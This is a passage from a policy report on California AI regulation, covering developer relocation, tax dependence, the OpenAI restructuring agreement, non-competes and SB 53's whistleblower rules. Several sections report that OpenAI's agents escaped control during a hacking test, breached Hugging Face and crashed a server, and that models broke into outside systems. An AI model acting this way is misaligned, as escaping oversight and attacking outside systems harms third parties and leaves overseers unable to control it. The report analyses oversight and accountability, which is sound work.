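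Settling the dispute over cost would require developers' records of how many hours they spent complying with SB 53 and how many more the New York and Illinois laws added. An increase of 10% would mean that copying had worked. If the hours doubled, the companies would have a real complaint about the patchwork, even though they could obey all three laws.

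## Can developers leave, and can their host states afford to lose them?

Frontier developers would find it hard to leave a state, although someone usually warns that AI companies will leave when a state proposes a rule they dislike. A company can change its legal address in weeks, but it cannot order its researchers to move, and most of the state's safety rules would still apply to it afterward. California could afford to lose any one developer, but its budget relies on the AI boom, so the end of the boom would hurt it badly.

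### Researchers, offices and charters

Researchers do better work near others in their field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 inventors and found that those who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field then produced more and better patents. The ten largest computer science clusters hold 69% of US inventors in that field. A computer scientist who moves from the median cluster to one at the 75th percentile in size becomes about 12% more productive, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019).

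Inventors become less productive when the high-tech cluster around them shrinks. The cluster in Rochester, New York, shrank by about half after digital photography ruined Kodak. By 2007, inventors there who worked outside Kodak and photography had become about 21% less productive relative to inventors in other cities.

These figures fit AI laboratories only loosely. Patents are a poor measure of work that developers often keep secret, and a company that moved thousands of researchers together would take part of its cluster with it. Still, the loss could be large. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $3 billion a year on researchers in San Francisco. If moving reversed a 12% gain in their output, the developer would lose about 11% of that output, or roughly $320 million a year, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

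That sum leaves out the researchers who would quit. They could find new work nearby, partly because California does not enforce non-competes, a policy some scholars think helped create the cluster. In its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI credited its growth "in large part" to being in California, with access to the state's talent. It had reason to flatter an official whose approval it needed, but its large San Francisco leases also suggest that it values the location.

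Offices are a weaker tie. A developer that left would owe rent until another tenant took the space, and demand from other AI companies would help it find one. Moving a charter to another state is usually easier still, since directors and stockholders can approve the change by vote and the offices and staff can stay where they are. SpaceX moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla.

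### Threats and departures

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned Senator Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

SB 53 was an easy test of the warning that developers would leave, because it demands much less. OpenAI pledged to stay in California four weeks after Newsom signed the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since kept large and growing offices in San Francisco. A law with binding standards would be a proper test.

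Elon Musk has moved more out of California than anyone else. He took Tesla's headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, after fighting county health officials over when its Fremont factory could reopen during the pandemic. But the factory stayed, and Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. In 2024, Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would also move to Texas, citing a California law on transgender students. When he founded xAI in 2023, however, he had based its research in the Bay Area. Its computers went to Memphis and later across the state line into Mississippi. Musk's choice to hire AI researchers in California after publicly giving up on the state is better evidence of the Bay Area cluster's value than what any company tells a legislator.

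A proposed tax produced the most recent departures. Proposition 40, which Californians voted on in November 2026, would have taken 5% of the net worth of anyone with at least $1 billion who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, found that six of the state's 214 billionaires had left before that date. They included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the film director Steven Spielberg, though Spielberg's representative said he had long planned to move. Together the six would have owed about $27 billion, over a quarter of what the tax's supporters expected it to raise.

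An entity connected to Brin closed or relocated 15 California companies, and more than 45 companies linked to Page filed to leave or become inactive, according to Fox Business' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin joins California exodus*. The founders' departure could cost the state a great deal of tax revenue, but Google's headquarters remained in Silicon Valley and none of its laboratories left California with them.

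### What would survive a move

If a developer moved all its offices and staff from San Francisco to Texas, California and New York would keep some of their power over it and lose the rest:

| Rule or tax | What it depends on | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety duties | Training a frontier model, plus a connection to California such as sales | Still apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | A model developed, deployed or operated partly in New York | Still applies |
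| California's consumer protection law | Business with Californians | Still applies |
| California's supervision of charities | Doing business or holding assets in California | Still applies |
| California's corporate income tax | The share of sales made in California | About the same |
| California's employment law | Where staff work | Ends for staff who move |
| California's income tax on staff | Where staff live and work | Mostly ends for staff who move |
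| San Francisco's office permits and business taxes | Mostly where the company operates | Mostly end |

Moving its head office to Texas would not generally cut a developer's California corporate tax. California taxes most companies that operate in several states on a share of their profit equal to California's share of their sales. If a developer earned $1 billion in taxable profit and made 12% of its sales in California, the state would tax $120 million of that profit. At the state's 8.84% rate, the developer would owe about $10.6 million.

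A developer could therefore reasonably leave California to escape its employment law or its taxes on highly paid staff. Moving to escape SB 53 makes little sense, because the developer would pay to move and still have to publish the same safety framework, although California might find the law harder to enforce.

### The tie OpenAI could not cut

OpenAI's charter was much harder to change than most. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A charity's assets must serve its purpose, and its directors cannot give them to investors just because that would help the business grow.

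Two states could enforce this. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes from a law on charitable assets that also covers nonprofits chartered elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state. Delaware would have kept its authority if OpenAI had moved its offices to Texas, as would California if OpenAI had tried to change its charter.

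Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent in May, OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. By then, however, it had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

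Delay was expensive for OpenAI. Part of a huge investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could therefore ask for a lot without going to court. In October they agreed not to object, in return for terms that included these:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
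- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit's board.
- OpenAI gives California 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change to the for-profit's mission or a move of its headquarters out of the state.
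- Senior managers meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit pays for experts whom the office hires to review major changes.

Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". But the signed promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, so the board could move the company if it decided the mission required it. The agreement gives Bonta three weeks' notice, during which he could go to court, but no explicit power to veto the move.

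Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion.

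### A year under the agreement

As written, the agreement goes further than SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety framework to comply with that law and the European Union's. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes it as a watered-down version of the company's older framework. The new framework largely covers publicly released models and says OpenAI "may" seek outside input on tests, whereas in the older one the company promised to work with outsiders. The Safety and Security Committee can order more than either framework requires.

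The committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is some of the best evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has affected when it releases models. But the committee already had this power in 2024, so the attorneys general preserved it rather than created it. It is also unclear whether the delays came before or after the agreement.

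The Hugging Face breach was a harder test of the agreement. Not For Private Gain says that on June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agreement covers safety decisions like these, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them in time to act.

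It might have struggled to act even if it had. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them supervise the company. In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board. His appointment met a requirement for a second director with no seat on the for-profit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

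Bonta has since sued OpenAI. His office served a subpoena in late September, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced, and filed the suit in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

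The state sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Moving to Texas would not get OpenAI out of the case. An injunction could require the company to change how it tests models, which would matter far more to it than a fine under SB 53.

The lawsuit also casts doubt on the 2025 agreement, which promised Bonta regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. A year later, his office alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of this. If the allegation is true, the state was better able to influence OpenAI's structure than to get the information it needed to supervise the company's models.

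### California's dependence on the boom

California collects much of its tax revenue from AI through employees' pay. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which are taxed as ordinary income at their price on the day the employee receives them. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares worth $400 each. At a tax rate of 10%, the state collects $40,000. If the price has fallen to $200 by the day the engineer receives them, the state collects $20,000, even though the engineer has the same job and has not moved.

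Technology companies' stock pay has become a large source of tax revenue for California. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2025) put the income tax withheld from it at more than $10 billion a year, and found that it accounted for a quarter of the recent growth in withholding. Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) cites the same office's estimate that gains from AI were adding about $11 billion to tax collections. That equals about 5% of the state's general fund, its main account for schools, health care and prisons. The two figures overlap, so they should not be added together.

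The richest 1% of Californians pay nearly half of all state personal income tax, which makes the state's budget unusually sensitive to the stock market. In 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office raised its revenue forecast and attributed the whole improvement to income tax driven by enthusiasm for AI, but warned that the surge probably would not last.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's latest forecast, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), includes a section on the risk that the stock market poses to the state's finances. Yu (2026) reported in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that Governor-elect Becerra faces a $2 billion deficit, which could reach $35 billion a year by 2028-29 if the AI boom ended abruptly in 2027.

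One developer's departure would do much less damage. Suppose it had 5,000 employees in California with average taxable pay of $1 million, again an invented figure. Taxed at 10%, they would pay $500 million a year, about 0.2% of the general fund. If half of them refused to move and joined other local companies at similar pay, the state would lose $250 million a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office names five companies as sources of stock pay, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Meta and Broadcom, and only two of them are frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could add a great deal if they list their shares.

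A safety law could reduce California's tax revenue without driving any developer away, if investors expected it to slow the whole industry and share prices fell. There is no sign that SB 53 did this, and the state raised its AI revenue forecast after the law took effect. Stricter rules would carry more risk, but so would a serious accident, which could frighten investors more than an audit requirement would.

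Some local governments depend more heavily on a few companies than California does. Santa Clara's city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, supplies 60% of its electricity to data centers, according to Mayer Brown's *Efforts to Regulate California Data Centers Falter* (2025). Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's densest group of data centers, and they fund over a third of its general budget. Much of that money comes from a tax on computer equipment, which companies have to replace every few years, so an owner could reduce its payments by installing the replacements elsewhere. Loudoun nevertheless ended automatic approval of new data centers in 2025.

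### The data center bills of 2025

Fear of losing business did influence California's legislation on data centers. Four bills from 2025, as Mayer Brown summarizes them, ended like this:

| Bill | What it originally proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 57 | A separate electricity charge for data centers, so that other customers would not pay their grid costs | Became a study, due by January 2027 |
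| AB 93 | Reports on water use to local suppliers | Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 222 | Reports on energy use, including the energy used to develop AI models | Stalled in a Senate committee |
| SB 58 | A partial sales tax exemption for data centers that invest in renewable energy | Died in committee |

The industry avoided every new obligation, though it did not get the tax cut proposed in SB 58. Newsom vetoed AB 93, writing that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without knowing their full effect on businesses and their customers. An earlier version of SB 57 would also have required data centers to install large batteries and pushed utilities to supply them with carbon-free power by 2030.

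Opponents of the bills warned that data centers would go to other states and take jobs with them. CalMatters' *Big Tech blocks California data center rules, leaving only a study requirement* cites a Stanford report that listed "valuable AI talent" among the things California could lose. This confuses data centers leaving with researchers leaving. Shaolei Ren, an AI researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told CalMatters that the location of data centers has little to do with where researchers live. California built its AI industry without the enormous data centers that other states have. The state's $10 billion comes from employees' pay, and a report on water use was very unlikely to drive those employees away.

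California may also have had more bargaining power over the data centers than its legislators used. Companies had asked for 18.7 gigawatts of electrical capacity for the centers, despite the state's high prices. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, concluded that the companies cared more about speed than cost. He suggested that the state offer faster approvals to companies that pay more of the cost of expanding the grid.

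It is hard to prove that dependence on tax revenue explains these results, because lobbying and doubts about the bills themselves could also have produced them. Newsom also signed SB 53 that autumn, so the same budget pressure did not stop him from regulating frontier models when the industry's objections were milder. In November 2026, his office recommended outside testing and shutdown powers for AI companies on the same day that the state's budget analysts warned about a stock market crash. But he was about to leave office, and Becerra will have to balance the budget.

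### Spending on elections

Companies and investors who stay in California can still fight its rules, and the campaign against Proposition 40, a wealth tax, showed how much they can spend. Billionaires put $378 million into defeating it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%. Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, so opponents spent less than half a cent for each dollar at stake, which was cheap even if the campaign had only a small effect on the result.

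Opponents had other advantages, including Newsom's support. Their money came from rich individuals protecting their own wealth, so it is only indirect evidence of how hard AI companies would fight a safety law. Voters also extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), so money did not defeat every tax on the wealthy.

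At the same election, voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets. Legislators cannot override it, so California will keep depending on income tax, including the tax on stock pay, unless voters change their minds.

Investors have also targeted individual legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such spending can influence even legislators the fund never attacks, because anyone who sponsors a safety bill has to expect well-funded opposition later.

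AI companies sometimes spend on opposing sides. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules. Industry spending has not stopped legislation either. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws in July 2026, with OpenAI's endorsement.

### Who gains from concentration

The concentration of developers in California weakens each one's position when it bargains with the state on its own. If OpenAI left over a rule that Anthropic was willing to obey, Anthropic would gain staff and California would lose little revenue.

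Having so many developers in one state makes the industry stronger when companies act together. They have one legislature to lobby, and it needs the taxes that their employees pay. Their donors live in the state, know its politicians and can pay for a ballot campaign. This concentration lowers the companies' costs of fighting the state, and it also makes leaving more expensive.

This helps explain California's record. The state passed a frontier law that developers could accept, and two attorneys general won real concessions from a single company that needed their approval. Proposals that united the industry against them, such as SB 1047 and the data center bills, mostly failed or became much weaker. OpenAI's support for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach suggests that companies' joint opposition to a rule can end once an accident changes the politics.

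Delaware depends heavily on fees from the companies it charters, and most of them could reincorporate elsewhere without moving any staff. It could still be firm with OpenAI because charity law made it so hard for the company to leave. A data center cannot be moved out of a county that relies on it, but the county may have little influence over the researchers who use it.

### Evidence to look for

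If California adopts binding standards in 2027, the best way to test developers' threat to leave will be to track where they hire. Researchers could compare the number of AI research jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the Bay Area with the number in Seattle, New York and London, before and after the law. They would learn very little from a change of headquarters. If the Bay Area's share of these jobs stayed level for two or three years, the threat would not seem credible.

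California's tax agency could settle how much the state depends on frontier developers by publishing the total income tax it collects from all their employees. If the total were $1 billion, the state could be much firmer with the developers than its politicians assume. A total of $10 billion would better justify the politicians' caution, at least if the companies could credibly threaten to leave together.

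Records from the governor's office would show whether officials discussed lost revenue when they weakened or vetoed a bill. For the OpenAI agreement, the most useful evidence would be the Safety and Security Committee's minutes from May to July 2026. They could show whether, before Hugging Face announced the attack, the committee knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped, and whether it tried to stop the tests.

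## Does employment law let staff check their employers?

California employment law gives AI researchers more power to leave a developer than to report it. A researcher can resign and join a rival the next day, and no contract with the old employer can prevent it. A researcher who stays and warns the state has some legal protection, but how much depends on the researcher's job, the size of the danger and who receives the warning. The power to leave may not make models safer, since researchers who change jobs take their knowledge to a competitor.

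### California's ban on non-competes

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or founding a rival for a period after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all of them, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. The law firm Allen Matkins, in *Newly Minted California Law Declares Void Noncompete Agreements Unenforceable*, traces the section to at least 1941, and the rule itself goes back to the state's 1872 civil code.

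Two laws strengthened the ban in January 2024. SB 699 made these contracts unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, even if the job was in another state, and the worker can sue. AB 1076 required courts to read the ban broadly. It also required employers to notify current and former employees in writing by February 14, 2024, that their non-competes were void, according to a National Law Review report published while the measure was still a bill. AI researchers often leave in groups, so limits on recruiting former colleagues matter too. California courts have struck down some of these limits, according to Haynes Boone's *California Doubles Down on Its Non-Compete Prohibition*.

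The 2024 rules also cover people who work for a California employer but live in a state that enforces non-competes, as Foley & Lardner's *New Legislation Extends California Noncompete Ban* (2023) explains. OpenAI cannot use a non-compete to stop an engineer who works from Texas from joining a competitor. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) gives the reverse example of an executive who signs a non-compete with a Texas employer and then takes a job in California. A California court should refuse to enforce the contract, but the old employer could sue first in Texas, where a judge might apply Texas law.

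Texas enforces non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope. Massachusetts generally limits them to a year. In 2025, Florida began letting employers bind some highly paid workers for up to four years. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. States therefore still set their own rules on non-competes.

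Google DeepMind's staff in London work under different terms. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers a year, while Google kept paying them. A year is long enough for a researcher's knowledge of frontier models to go out of date. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said that staff wrote to him every week asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

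### What the research found

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. The ban let engineers take what they had learned to a new company, while employers in Massachusetts could use non-competes to keep engineers from leaving. Because his argument was historical and Silicon Valley had other advantages, later researchers tried to measure the ban's effect.

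Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly government survey to study how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers between 1994 and 2001. The monthly rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley, or roughly 40% above the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests the cause was statewide. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, although the state's ban on noncompete agreements covers them too. The ban probably allows frequent job changes but isn't enough to cause them.

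Michigan provided a better test when its legislators repealed an old ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers relative to the others, and the drop was larger for those with specialized skills. Frontier AI researchers are among the most specialized inventors, so a non-compete would probably reduce their mobility more than the average inventor's.

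The most comprehensive study, by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023), covered every state's changes in the enforceability of noncompete agreements from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting, weighted by citations from later patents, by 16 to 19% over the next ten years. The slower spread of ideas outweighed the added reason companies have to invest in research when they can keep their staff.

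These studies support California's ban on non-competes if the goal is more invention, but none of them measured safety. If AI research follows the same pattern, the ban speeds up work on dangerous capabilities along with other AI work.

### More objectors and closer rivals

Free movement between employers could make AI safer because a researcher who can easily find another job risks less by objecting. Managers have to listen, at least to researchers they would struggle to replace. Researchers can also take safety methods with them when they leave, and if a company won't change, they can found one that works differently.

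Staff moving to rivals could also make AI more dangerous by shrinking the top developer's lead. A company six months ahead of its closest rival, for example, can spend two months testing a new model and still release first. If the rival hires several of its researchers and closes the gap to one month, the company would lose its lead by running the same tests.

Anthropic's history shows both effects. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, partly over disagreements about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. A one-year non-compete would have delayed them and might have broken up the group. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks, and SB 53 then made such frameworks compulsory. But Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's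 strongest competitors, and the two now race to release better models. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without Anthropic.

Employees' most forceful use of their freedom to leave did not make OpenAI more accountable. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within a week. The employees, many of whom owned shares in the business, had overruled a board that existed to supervise the company on the public's behalf.

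### The price of leaving and speaking

The ban on non-competes governs where people may work, but OpenAI restricted what they could say. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, told a Senate hearing that the terms also barred people from revealing that they had signed, the San Francisco Public Press reported. OpenAI backed down after journalists exposed the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which complained that confidentiality agreements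 still kept them from voicing concerns.

Unvested shares, which an employee has not yet earned, are an ordinary and legal restraint on quitting. A researcher who receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and resigns after one gives up $6 million. A rival may make up the loss with shares of its own, but a university or a safety charity could rarely afford to. Moving to another frontier developer is therefore financially easier than leaving the industry.

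Confidentiality terms and trade-secret law limit what people can reveal. A former employee may say that a company is careless but usually may not publish the internal test results that would prove it. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking secrets about its chatbot, Grok, before a planned move to OpenAI. Federal law protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover someone who goes to a journalist, or whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal.

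Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a large effect without any leaked documents. Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. If staff can endorse such a warning and keep their jobs, they have more freedom to speak, at least at Anthropic at that moment, than OpenAI's 2024 terms would suggest.

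It is harder to find a case where Coxon changed a decision about a model. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in attention to AI risk, which grew when the chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to ban superintelligence, which he announced later that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some tests in the summer, after their models broke into outside systems. A general warning can influence voters and legislators, but it gives an investigator no specific test or decision to examine.

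In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice rules out moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, the kind of departure that California's law makes easiest. Departures would put pressure on developers if more people left than the companies could replace. If only a few left, the developers would carry on with fewer people inside who might object to a dangerous test or know enough to report one.

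### Who can report a danger under SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower clauses are for those who stay. They add to California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any industry from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 lets some employees at frontier developers report a danger even if no law has been broken. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls them "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Protection depends on a person's job and on what the person reports:

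| Who reports | Violation of law | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 made the protection for reporting violations more useful by creating new kinds of violation. Any employee can now report that a large developer has ignored its own safety framework or made a misleading statement about it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Before 2026, breaking a voluntary safety promise was usually not illegal, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection.

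It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The institute thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only a small team working on catastrophic risk. Before deciding whether to speak, an employee would have to guess which reading a court will choose.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although the general law protects employees who report a violation to any government agency.

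Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. That schedule may be too slow for a fast-moving incident. Hugging Face announced the breach only 19 days after OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, so a quarterly summary could have reached the directors long after the attack.

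A covered employee can sue a developer that punishes them for making a report. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. These provisions matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which the institute puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

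### What legislators removed

An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The San Francisco Public Press found that drafts had also included board members and corporate officers until amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, cut the list to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that developers feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that too many protected people might use the law unfairly.

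The fear about secrets is reasonable, but legislators could have addressed it by limiting who receives the reports. The state already keeps employees' reports out of public records. The law's exclusion of contractors leaves out many of the people who do safety tests. According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, outside evaluators also lost their protection at the last minute, so a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a serious finding to a regulator.

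SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before it hurts anyone. The San Francisco Public Press also concluded that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, which appears to be a misreading. Most "critical safety incidents" do require actual harm, but the law's whistleblower protections use the term only to help define which employees are covered. Senator Wiener gave roughly this answer when the newspaper asked him.

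A more serious obstacle is that the danger must reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A safety researcher who foresaw 40 deaths would have no protection unless the company was also breaking the law. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold. It covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it protects contractors. A contractor in New York therefore has more protection when reporting some dangers than a member of OpenAI's safety team in California.

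In its November lawsuit, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI engineer had told Bonta's office in late June, before the attack, that the agents might have escaped, the engineer would have been taking a legal risk, whether or not they were a covered employee. To be protected, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, and could have argued that escaped hacking agents might do far more damage than they later did. Any other engineer would have needed evidence that OpenAI was breaking a law, for example by departing from its published framework.

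A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would have made the engineer's position clearer. It would protect AI employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard. They note that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered a version in June 2026 that would also cover contractors.

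Even with better protection, whistleblowing would still depend on an official who can understand the report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and the survey came from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded.

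### The October firings

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

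The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the breach, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been negotiating an agreement among developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

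OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge who is right. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 may not protect what he told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. He would have a better claim if he had raised a catastrophic danger with his managers and could show that this contributed to his firing. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

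In California, an employer can usually dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. OpenAI could therefore immediately fire the three researchers, who are also free to join a rival right away. They warned that their firing had made colleagues more afraid to disagree. If they are right, the damage will be greatest among people who work with outside evaluators, at a time when California is considering making independent testing compulsory.

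### Comparing California with London

Google could provide one of the best tests of whether AI researchers are more willing to object when they are free to move to a competitor. It employs AI researchers in California, where non-competes are void, and in London, where DeepMind has used them. A study could compare how many people with similar jobs and seniority in each place criticize the company's safety practices, resign over them or found a rival. British and American laws on dismissal and defamation also differ, so the comparison would be imperfect, but finding many more such people in California would still be good evidence that non-competes discourage objections.

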